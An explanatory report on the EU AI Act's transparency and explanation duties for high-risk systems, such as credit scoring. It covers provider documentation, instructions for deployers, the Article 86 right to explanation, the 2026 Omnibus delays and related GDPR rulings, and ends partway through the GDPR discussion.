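# Explanation and transparency under the EU AI Act, and whether explainability research can deliver them

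## What is a high-risk AI system, and what do transparency and explanation mean?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages up to August 2028. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Companies that develop these systems must document them and make them understandable to the organisations that use them. In many cases, people can also demand an explanation when one of these organisations makes a decision about them. Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that develops techniques for showing, in a form people can read, why a model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general.

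The duties exist because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a given prediction or decision. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page, this makes it hard to judge whether someone who applied for a job or a public benefit was unfairly disadvantaged. Whether XAI can help depends first on what the law requires, whom it binds, and what lawyers mean by words such as "transparent", which computer scientists use more narrowly.

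### A product-safety law with four risk classes

The drafters modelled the Act on the EU's safety rules for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices, under which a manufacturer must show that a product meets set requirements before selling it. The developer of a high-risk AI system must likewise put it through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and then affix the CE marking also used on toys and electrical goods. For some systems, an outside organisation called a notified body carries out the assessment. National market surveillance authorities supervise the systems on sale.

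Because the Act is based on product-safety law, which regulates products and their makers before any harm occurs, most of its transparency duties concern information that developers give to authorities and business customers. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no individual right to an explanation for people affected by a decision. That right was added later.

The Commission sorts AI systems into four classes. The first covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The second class is high-risk systems, which are lawful if they meet the Act's requirements. The third is systems that pose a risk of deception, such as chatbots, for which Article 50 requires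 disclosure. The remaining systems face almost no duties. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, the large models on which many chatbots run.

A system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the developer specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A model that predicts late payment could fall in the lowest class if its developer sells it for planning a company's cash flow, but in the high-risk class if the developer sells it for assessing people applying for loans.

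### The two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6, an AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. One is based on Annex I, a list of EU product laws. According to the European Commission, the system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must also require a third-party conformity assessment. The Commission gives AI for robot-assisted surgery as one example.

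In July 2026 the EU narrowed this route by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Software that only assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the Act's requirements on documentation and transparency do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The developer of an AI safety system for an industrial robot will therefore look there for its duties.

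The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes scoring exams, sorting CVs, remote biometric identification and deciding who gets access to essential services. Credit scoring belongs to the last group. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, tells its members that AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons is high-risk. A provider can avoid the label if it concludes that its listed system poses no significant risk of harm, but it must document that assessment and register the system. The exception does not cover systems that profile individuals, as credit scoring does.

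### The parties, and an invented loan refusal

A small invented case helps to keep the parties and their duties apart. A software firm trains a credit-scoring model on records of past loans and sells it to a bank. The model uses two facts about each applicant: whether the person has held the same job for more than a year, and whether the person has a record free of arrears, that is, of missed payments on earlier debts. It computes

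score = 50 + 20 (job held over a year) + 10 (no arrears) + 10 (both)

and the bank approves loans at a score of 70 or more. Only four results are possible.

| Applicant | Score | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|
| New job, arrears | 50 | Refusal |
| New job, no arrears | 60 | Refusal |
| Job held over a year, arrears | 70 | Approval |
| Job held over a year, no arrears | 90 | Approval |

The applicant has no arrears but started a new job recently, scores 60 and is refused. Because of the last term in the formula, having been in the job for more than a year adds 20 points for someone with arrears and 30 for someone without. Even someone who can see the whole formula therefore can't give a single figure for how many points the longer employment adds.

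The firm is the provider because it develops the system and places it on the market under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. Both definitions are in Article 3. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces that article as amended. A bank that built its own model and used it under its own name would be both provider and deployer. The applicant is an affected person, a term that appears in the Act's statement of scope but not among its definitions.

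The Act covers a system only if it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* state that some automated decision-making software falls outside this definition. A points table that bank staff wrote by hand would probably fall outside it. The firm in this example learned the numbers from data, which brings its model much closer to the definition, though a lawyer could still dispute whether so small a formula qualifies. The example assumes that it does. That dispute would be harder to sustain for commercial models with hundreds of inputs.

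### When the duties apply

The original Act would have applied the high-risk rules to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates a few days before the first of them. The amended Article 113 now gives these dates for the classification rules, the requirements for systems, and the duties of providers and deployers:

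| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules, Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules, Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 50 disclosure | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, with a short transition for some marking duties |

In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union explained that it was delaying the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were late. The standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, once the Official Journal has cited that standard. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality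 management. The Commission had first proposed that the start of the high-risk rules depend on the availability of standards and similar aids, but Parliament and Council agreed on fixed dates.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, doubts that the delay solves anything, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". (Raposo counts a delay of seventeen months for Annex III systems, but the dates give sixteen.) This is harsh on the Omnibus as a whole, since the machinery change alone takes an industry out of the Act's direct reach. But it is almost literally true of explanation, because the amending text gives providers more time without changing the wording of Article 13, on transparency towards deployers, or Article 86, on explanations to affected persons.

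Some high-risk systems will never have to meet these duties. Under the amended Article 111, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. A system counts as already on the market if the provider lawfully sold at least one unit of the same type and model before then. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the software firm in the example had first sold its model in November 2027 and never redesigned it, the bank could keep using it to score applicants without the high-risk duties applying. The example therefore has the firm bring the model to market in 2028.

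### Article 50: disclosure without explanation

Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, also has "transparency obligations" in its heading, but it deals with deception and is separate from the high-risk rules. A Commission statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* lists the duties. Providers must let people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and must add machine-readable marks to generated content so that others can detect it. Deployers must tell people about deep fakes, AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty.

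None of this requires anyone to give reasons for a decision. If the bank delivers its refusal through a chatbot, Article 50 entitles the applicant to know only that the messages come from a machine, and does not require the bank to mention the new job or the score of 60. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret Article 50, so they offer little to a bank that wants to know how to explain a credit score.

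### What the words mean in the Act

Article 3 defines dozens of terms, but not transparency, interpretability or explanation. The nearest thing to a definition is in recital 27, part of the non-binding preamble, where transparency covers traceability and explainability, making people aware that they are dealing with a machine, informing deployers about what a system can and cannot do, and informing affected persons about their rights. This meaning is broad enough to include both chatbot labels and technical manuals.

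The operative text is more specific. Article 13, in the consolidated version on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Transparency therefore depends on what a deployer can do with the system. Under the article, the appropriate type and degree of transparency depend on the duties that the provider and deployer have to fulfil. For the bank's loan officer, interpreting the number 60 means understanding what it stands for and how much weight to give it.

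Article 13 uses the word "explain" only where it requires the instructions for use to describe, "where applicable", the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 86 uses the idea more strongly, allowing certain affected persons to obtain an explanation from the deployer. An explanation in this sense is an account of a decision that one party owes another, whether or not software helped to produce the account.

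### What they mean in computer science

*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) is an early comparison of the legal and technical vocabularies. It is based on the 2021 proposal for the Act, which called deployers "users". The paper notes that computer scientists disagree about the terms. Some treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing, but the paper distinguishes between them.

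A model is interpretable, in their account, if it is simple enough for a reasonably skilled person to see how the output follows from the input without further help. The loan formula is interpretable because anyone who can read it can add 50 and 10. A system is explainable if it automatically generates an explanation along with its output. The formula alone is not explainable, because a list of weights may mean nothing to a layperson. If the firm adds a program that prints "your short time in your current job lowered your score", the system becomes explainable. A neural network with millions of parameters can be explainable in this sense even though it is impossible to read, but its explanation has to come from a separate, post-hoc computation that may misrepresent how the network reached its result.

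Gyevnar and colleagues also distinguish justification, which gives reasons to think a decision is good but need not describe how it was made. "People in new jobs miss more payments, so caution is sensible" would justify the refusal even if an entirely different formula had produced the score.

"Bridging the Transparency Gap" argues that explainable AI (XAI) research and the law understand transparency differently. Computer scientists who look only at the algorithm equate transparency with interpretability, and XAI treats it as an end in itself, a formal property of a model. In law, transparency is a means to other ends, such as accountability and the protection of rights, and it covers the whole relationship between a system, its makers, its users and the people it affects. These ends can require different information. An explanation that gives a loan officer good reason to accept a score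 may be useless for working out who is to blame if the score is wrong. The paper warns that technical explainability could displace the wider legal idea, or that legislators could overestimate XAI and write requirements nobody could meet.

The legal part of this diagnosis has held up well, since the adopted Article 13 expressly ties transparency to fulfilling other duties. The criticism of XAI is too sweeping and fits the field's standard algorithmic techniques better than the field as a whole, because the paper itself cites research that sorts explanations by audience and work on explanation as a social exchange.

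The Act requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output, but it never defines "output". Its definition of an AI system only gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples. In the loan case, the output is most naturally the model's score of 60. The bank refused the loan because it had set its threshold at 70, and at a threshold of 60 the same applicant would have been approved. The software firm can describe how its model arrives at 60, but the bank chose the threshold, so a method that explains only the model will leave that choice out.

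## What must providers document and tell the organisations that use their systems?

The provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation, which is for authorities and notified bodies, and instructions for use, which are for deployers. In the loan example, the software firm must finish both before it sells its model, and the bank will normally see only the instructions.

### The technical file under Article 11 and Annex IV

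Article 11 requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to check this. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents in nine points, to be included "as applicable to the relevant AI system".

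Point 1 is a general description of the system. It covers its intended purpose, version and hardware, the forms in which the provider sells it, and the interface the deployer sees. It also includes the instructions for use, so an authority can compare what the firm told the bank with the rest of the file.

Point 2, the longest, covers how the provider built the system, including any pre-trained models or tools from other companies. The provider must set out the general logic of the system and its algorithms, and the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them. It must also describe what the system is designed to optimise for, "the relevance of the different parameters", the expected output, and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. A provider that gave up some accuracy so that bank staff could understand the model would record that trade-off here.

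The annex does not define "parameters". In machine learning the word usually means the numbers a model has learned, such as the 20 points for longer employment, but people also use it loosely for the inputs. The loan formula is small enough for the firm to describe both easily. For a neural network with millions of learned numbers, only a description of the inputs would be much use to an authority.

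Point 2 also covers the system's architecture, data, planned changes, testing and cybersecurity. The provider describes where the data records came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them. For testing, it supplies the metrics for accuracy and robustness, an account of potentially discriminatory impacts, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

The provider must also assess which human oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret its outputs. Point 3 repeats this requirement and also covers accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of discrimination. Neither point mentions explainability methods or explanations of individual outputs. Annex IV uses the word "explaining" only about how software components fit together.

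The remaining points cover the following:

- why the performance metrics suit the system (point 4)
- the risk management system (point 5)
- changes over the system's lifetime (point 6)
- the harmonised standards that the provider applied (point 7)
- the declaration of conformity (point 8)
- the plan for monitoring the system after sale (point 9)

A provider that applied no harmonised standards must describe in detail how it met the requirements, so the delay in writing standards makes the documentation longer. In the Omnibus, the European Union dropped a planned binding template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

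Providers of products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, need only one technical file for both the Act and the product law. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection. In those cases, it may limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15, including those on documentation and transparency. These allowances do not apply to Annex III uses such as credit scoring.

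### Information from suppliers, and a simpler form for smaller firms

A provider that builds on another company's model can't describe that model without the supplier's help. Under the amended Article 25, the two must agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

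A deployer can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter of a training course on an EU website, gives the example of a financial institution that uses a system built for fraud detection to assess credit risk. The institution must then meet the provider's duties, including the technical file. The amended Article 25 obliges the original developer to hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The developer is exempt from this duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

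Small and medium-sized enterprises may provide the Annex IV information in simplified form. The Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, which the law firm CMS describes as companies with roughly 250 to 749 employees. The Commission must draw up a form that covers the same elements as the full file. Companies that choose the simplified route must use this form, and notified bodies must accept it. Article 13 has no simplified option, so a firm with ten employees must give the organisations that use its system the same kinds of information as a large firm.

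### Logs and retention periods

The technical file describes the system in general. For individual cases, Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the article, lists three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and allowing deployers to monitor the system in operation.

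Article 12 of the Act lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that providers of other systems have to work out which data serve the three purposes. Its suggestions include signs of drift (a gradual change in the data that a system receives) and inputs that cause unwanted behaviour.

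In the loan case, a useful entry would record the date, the model version, the two facts about the applicant and the score of 60. Article 12 does not require the firm to log reasons, but anyone with this entry and the formula can recompute the score. With a neural network, the firm could rerun the model on the logged inputs months later and compute a post-hoc explanation, if it had kept the version that produced the score. The documents must match that version too. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* warns that even comprehensive documentation can mislead if it describes a version of the system other than the one in use.

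The provider must keep the technical file for ten years, as the software company Openlayer tells its customers. Under Article 18, this period starts when the system goes on the market or into service. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a guide to compliance software, gives the six-month minimum but adds that high-risk systems need ten years. That appears to mix up the two rules, since the logging duty applies only to high-risk systems.

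If the applicant challenges the refusal after a year, the firm will still have its description of the model but may no longer have the record of what the model did in this case. Banks are less likely to have this problem because the Act requires them to keep logs as part of their records under financial services law, which may set a longer retention period.

### Impact assessments and the public register

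The bank must also produce a written assessment of its own. Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess how their use of a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they start using it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, these are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of the systems in points 5(b) and 5(c) of Annex III. Point 5(b) covers credit scoring, so the bank must do an assessment even though it is a private company. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

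The assessment describes how the bank will use the system, which groups it may affect, the specific risks of harm to them, how people will oversee the system, and what the bank will do if the harm occurs. When assessing the risks, the bank must take into account the information the provider gave it under Article 13, so an omission in the instructions can carry over into the assessment.

The Commission published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments on 16 November 2026 and invites comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The duty to carry them out applies from 2 December 2027, and deployers must send the results to the market surveillance authority. If a bank has already covered a point in its data protection impact assessment, the Omnibus lets it refer to that document or copy the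 relevant part.

Article 49 requires providers of most Annex III systems to register themselves and the system in an EU database before sale. Under Annex VIII, the entry must include a concise description of the system's inputs and operating logic and, except for law enforcement and migration systems, the instructions for use. The database is largely public, so someone refused a loan could read the instructions that the provider of a credit-scoring system gave the bank, though the provider will have written them for lenders.

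Providers that decide their listed system is not high-risk make a shorter entry. The Omnibus deleted two items from that entry, including the summary of the provider's grounds for the decision. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but the public will not see the summary.

The postponement of the high-risk rules covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but the duty to register high-risk systems is in Section 5 (Article 49). Still, that duty can hardly take effect before the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

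### Article 13 and the instructions for use

The first paragraph of Article 13 requires the system itself to be designed so that it is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The degree of transparency required depends on the duties in Section 3 of the same chapter. For the bank, these include following the instructions, assigning people to oversee the system, and monitoring how it works.

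The second paragraph requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. Adding detail makes instructions more complete but less concise, and the article leaves the provider to balance the two.

The third paragraph lists the minimum contents. Some items are unconditional, including the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and the foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Others carry a qualifier, and the wording varies in the text that the European Commission publishes:

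| Point | What the instructions must contain | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(iv) | The system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output | "where applicable" |
| (b)(v) | Performance for specific persons or groups | "when appropriate" |
| (b)(vi) | Specifications for input data, or other relevant information about the data sets | "when appropriate" |
| (b)(vii) | Information that enables deployers to interpret the output | "where applicable" |
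| (c) | Changes that the provider planned in advance | "if any" |
| (d) | Human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs | none |
| (f) | Mechanisms for collecting, storing and interpreting logs | "where relevant" |

Points (b)(iv) and (b)(vii), which deal most directly with explanation and interpretation, are both conditional. Whether a provider may leave them out depends on the meaning of "applicable", which the Act does not define.

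### Both documents for the loan model

The table below shows a draft of some of the firm's text for each document. All the figures are invented. "Default" means missing three payments within two years.

| Subject | Technical file, for authorities | Instructions for use, for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Score = 50 + 20 (job held over a year) + 10 (no arrears) + 10 (both). We added the last term because longer employment reduced defaults more among borrowers without arrears. | The score depends on whether the applicant has held the same job for over a year and has a record free of arrears. No other fact affects it. |
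| Aim and meaning | We fitted the points so that every 10 points doubles the number of repaid loans per default. We assume that future applicants resemble past borrowers. | A higher score means a lower risk. Among past borrowers, one in five defaulted at a score of 60 and one in nine at 70. |
| Data | Three banks supplied records of 54,000 personal loans. We held back 10,800 for testing. The records leave out everyone whom the banks refused. | Use the score only for personal loans. It may be less reliable for the kinds of applicants that banks have usually refused. |
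| Test results | Defaults: 300 of 900 loans at score 50, 300 of 1,500 at 60, 200 of 1,800 at 70, and 200 of 6,600 at 90. At 60, 75 of 500 borrowers under 25 defaulted, against 225 of 1,000 older ones. | At 60, the score overstates the risk for applicants under 25. Of these borrowers 15% defaulted, against 22.5% of older ones. |
| Help with interpretation | Loan officers need to see how each fact affects the score. The screen recalculates it with one fact changed. We checked this for all four combinations. | Beside each score, the screen shows what the score would be if one fact were different. For an applicant with a new job and no arrears, it shows 60, and 90 for a job held over a year. |
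| Threshold | The system returns a score. It does not approve or refuse loans. | You choose the score at which you approve loans. Record your reasons for choosing it. |

An authority can use the left-hand column to check the firm's work, for instance by confirming that the ratio of repaid loans to defaults rises from two at a score of 50 to four at 60 and eight at 70, as the firm intended. The loan officer has little use for those figures but needs to know what a score of 60 means, when not to rely on it, and that the bank is responsible for the threshold.

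Trade secrets are another reason for the difference. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* notes that the Act requires authorities to keep information confidential, especially intellectual property and trade secrets, so the firm can disclose its formula to them at less risk. Article 13 doesn't list the formula or its weights among the contents of the instructions. This formula has only four possible results, so the bank could soon work it out from its own cases, but a model with hundreds of inputs would be much harder to reconstruct.

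### Does Article 13 require an explainability method?

Suppose the firm's software had no screen for recalculating the score, and the instructions didn't mention one. The bank could still interpret a score of 60 from the rest of the instructions, because the model is so simple. A neural network with hundreds of inputs is harder to interpret. Lawyers can read Article 13 as requiring the provider to build in a method that explains such a model's outputs, or as requiring the provider only to describe such a method if the system has one.

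*Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024) takes the stricter view that the Act mandates explainability and requires providers to ensure explanations of "system operations and individual outputs". The best textual support is the first paragraph of Article 13, which regulates how the provider designs the system. If deployers can't interpret an opaque model's output, describing its opacity in the manual does not fix the design. Point (d) also requires the instructions to cover the technical measures "put in place" to help with interpretation, with no qualifier, and Annex IV requires the provider to assess which such measures are needed. Both provisions seem to presuppose that the provider has done something to make outputs interpretable.

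By contrast, Panigutti and colleagues, all European Commission researchers, argued in *The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act* (2023) that the draft Act neither required explainability methods nor banned black-box models. Their case rested partly on the limits of current methods. As Nannini recounts, they found that the explanations these methods produce can be unstable, have no standard method of evaluation, and may encourage people to rely too much on AI suggestions.

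The Commission's 2021 proposal had no equivalent of points (b)(iv) and (b)(vii), but the adopted wording further supports this view. If every high-risk system had to be able to explain its output, "where applicable" in point (b)(iv) would seem to have no purpose. Article 14, on human oversight, similarly refers to the interpretation tools and methods "available", which suggests that some systems may have few. Article 13 requires that deployers be able to *interpret* an output, which they may be able to do without knowing how the model produced it. For example, a loan officer who knows that one in five past borrowers with a score of 60 defaulted can give that score a sensible weight.

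Supporters of a duty to build in an explanation method could argue that "where applicable" excuses only systems that need no separate explanation feature, such as a formula that staff can read for themselves. The words would then still have a purpose. Point (b)(vii) favours this reading. It applies the same words to the information that deployers need to interpret the output, yet the first paragraph requires every high-risk system to be interpretable. The words there must therefore mean something closer to "if this kind of system needs it", and can't sensibly mean "if the provider happens to have such information". If the drafters had meant "if it exists", they could also have written "if any", as they did in point (c). But they didn't use these qualifiers consistently enough to settle the matter. Point (a) requires the instructions to name the provider's authorised representative "where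 applicable", which in practice means if there is one.

"Technical measures" in point (d) covers much more than explainability methods, which weakens the argument from that point. A provider could help deployers interpret outputs by choosing a simpler model, displaying past default rates beside each score, or flagging applicants unlike those in the training data. A poor explainability method could put the provider in breach, since the second paragraph requires the information in the instructions to be correct.

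Article 13 is best read as requiring a result and leaving the means to the provider. No provision prescribes an explainability method, but the provider of an opaque model may still need one if deployers can't otherwise meet their duties. If the bank's staff must be able to spot a wrong score in an individual case, general default rates will not be enough, and the firm will have to supply information about that case or use a more readable model. On that reading, Nannini's statement is too broad as a description of Article 13, though it may prove right in practice for many opaque systems. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which could narrow the disagreement, but only the courts can settle it.

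On this reading, the firm could argue that it has met Article 13 even if its system gives the bank nothing to put in an explanation to the applicant. Article 13 ties the degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of Chapter III, but the deployer's duty to explain decisions to affected persons is in Article 86, in a different chapter. The bank could reply that using a score "appropriately" includes being able to account for it afterwards. To avoid litigating the question, the bank can use its contract to require the firm to supply the information it needs.

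## What explanation can a person affected by a decision demand?

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person refused a loan can ask the bank, but not the software firm that built the model, for an explanation. Borrowers have a similar right under two other EU laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023. The three rights overlap, and the AI Act adds the least for a refused loan.

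### The four conditions of Article 86

The European Parliament added the right to an explanation to the draft Act in June 2023. In a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) call it the only individual right in the Act in the strict sense. People can also complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, but Wendehorst and Dorffner consider that a procedural remedy.

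The decision must first involve a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than the safety components of critical infrastructure in point 2. The article doesn't cover systems that are high-risk because of Annex I, so a patient whose treatment depended on AI in a medical device can't use it to demand an explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that the right also doesn't apply if the provider has properly exempted a listed system because it poses no significant risk. But a deployer can't avoid the duty to explain by claiming to have used a high-risk system only for a minor task, since any deployer could defeat a request that way.

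The deployer must also have taken the decision "on the basis of the output". Recital 171 narrows this to decisions based mainly on the output. Wendehorst and Dorffner think the article covers any use of the output that could substantially influence the result, because otherwise the article would add little to the GDPR. The recital weakens their reading but cannot override the article. The dispute matters most when an official considers the output alongside other factors. The loan decision meets the requirement on either reading because it is based mainly on the score.

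Third, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. A decision has legal effects if it creates, removes or changes someone's legal position. Nobody has a general right to a loan, so a refusal probably has no legal effect, but it is similarly significant. The phrase in Article 86 comes from the GDPR, whose recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

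Finally, the person must believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That belief is enough, so a bank can't insist on proof of discrimination before it explains a refusal. The person may need the explanation to find out whether there was any discrimination. For example, a 23-year-old applicant might suspect age discrimination without knowing that the firm's tests show that the score overstates the risk for people under 25.

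### What the deployer owes

A person who meets these conditions can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article sets no deadline or form for the explanation, and it does not mention the model's logic.

Under recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. "Our system scored your application and the score was too low" arguably covers both points, but the applicant could not use it to check whether the bank had the right facts. The bank should therefore at least give the score of 60, its own threshold of 70, and the facts about the applicant that produced the score.

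Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that consumers learn little from formulas and weights, and that a right to explanation should also include a legal justification of the decision. This would help applicants judge whether a refusal was lawful. A justification on its own would be easy to abuse, because a bank could offer respectable reasons that had played no part in the score. Górski avoids this problem by asking for a legal justification in addition to a technical explanation.

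EU law, or national law that complies with it, can restrict the right to an explanation under Article 86. The right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

Because people can't ask about a system they don't know about, Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people, without being asked, that a high-risk system is being used on them. This duty is wider than the one in Article 86 because it covers any decision about a person that the system makes or helps to make, however small the decision's effect. For law enforcement, a separate directive governs what the authorities must disclose. Someone who suspects that AI was involved has no proof if the deployer doesn't disclose it. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that where there are objective signs of AI use, such as its being common in the sector, the company should have to give some account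 of how it reached its decision.

The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 26, but none for breaches of Article 86, for which member states must provide their own penalties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) closed this gap only for companies that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, which do not include ordinary banks. The Office can now fine those companies for breaching any applicable provision. Austrian borrowers can take some disputes with banks to a free or cheap conciliation service, but Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that the service requires a contract between the parties, so someone the bank has refused cannot use it.

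### Has the right begun to apply?

Lawyers can read the amended dates in two ways. On one reading, people have had the right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because Article 113 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, stresses that the general date still stands. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also notes that the deferral is "limited to Chapter III", although its example is the disclosure duties and it does not mention Article 86.

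*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the other view, that the right takes practical effect on the high-risk timetable, from 2 December 2027. The textual argument is that Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. One could reply that the list in Annex III can be consulted without Article 6.

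The amended Article 111 exempts the "operators" of older systems from "this Regulation", including Article 86, unless the systems' design changes significantly. Operators include deployers, such as a bank that uses a credit-scoring system. Every credit-scoring system in use today counts as an older system, because the high-risk rules have not started to apply. A bank that uses one to refuse a loan in December 2026 therefore owes no explanation under Article 86, even though the article is formally in force.

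If a private company never redesigns its older system, the people it affects may never gain the right to an explanation under Article 86. For people affected by systems intended for public authorities, the right applies by the 2030 deadline at the latest. There is no similar uncertainty about when the duty to inform under Article 26(11) applies, because it is in the postponed part of Chapter III. The loan model in the example reaches the market in 2028, so both articles cover it.

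### The GDPR and the Court's two credit-score rulings

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The controller, the organisation that determines why and how the data are processed (here, the bank), must normally answer within one month. Under Article 22, an organisation may make a significant decision solely by automated means only if this is necessary for a contract, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

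Scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to have an individual decision explained, because the words "explanation of the decision reached" appear only in a recital. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the rules also cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank might hope to avoid them by having an employee sign off each score. The EU's Court of Justice has since dealt with both problems.

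The first ruling, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023), concerned a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA. When the person asked about the score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted in EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*). Had it ruled otherwise, the person could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the lender would have been the only decision-maker and it did not have the information.

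Suppose the bank's loan officers are allowed to depart from the score but almost never do. The Court's test in *SCHUFA* is how heavily the decision depends on the score. The bank could argue that its case is different because the score and the final decision in *SCHUFA* came from different companies, but the dependence is the same inside one company. Wendehorst and Dorffner think the ruling removed much of the need for a separate right to an explanation in the AI Act.

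The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), settled what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found their credit standing too weak. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and an Austrian court found that it had not done so adequately. Vienna's city administration then declined to enforce that judgment, saying Dun & Bradstreet had already disclosed enough. The customer challenged this, and the Vienna administrative court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" means.

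The Court held that people can require the controller to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to find and easy to understand, even when the model is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because people need to understand the decision well enough to contest it under Article 22.

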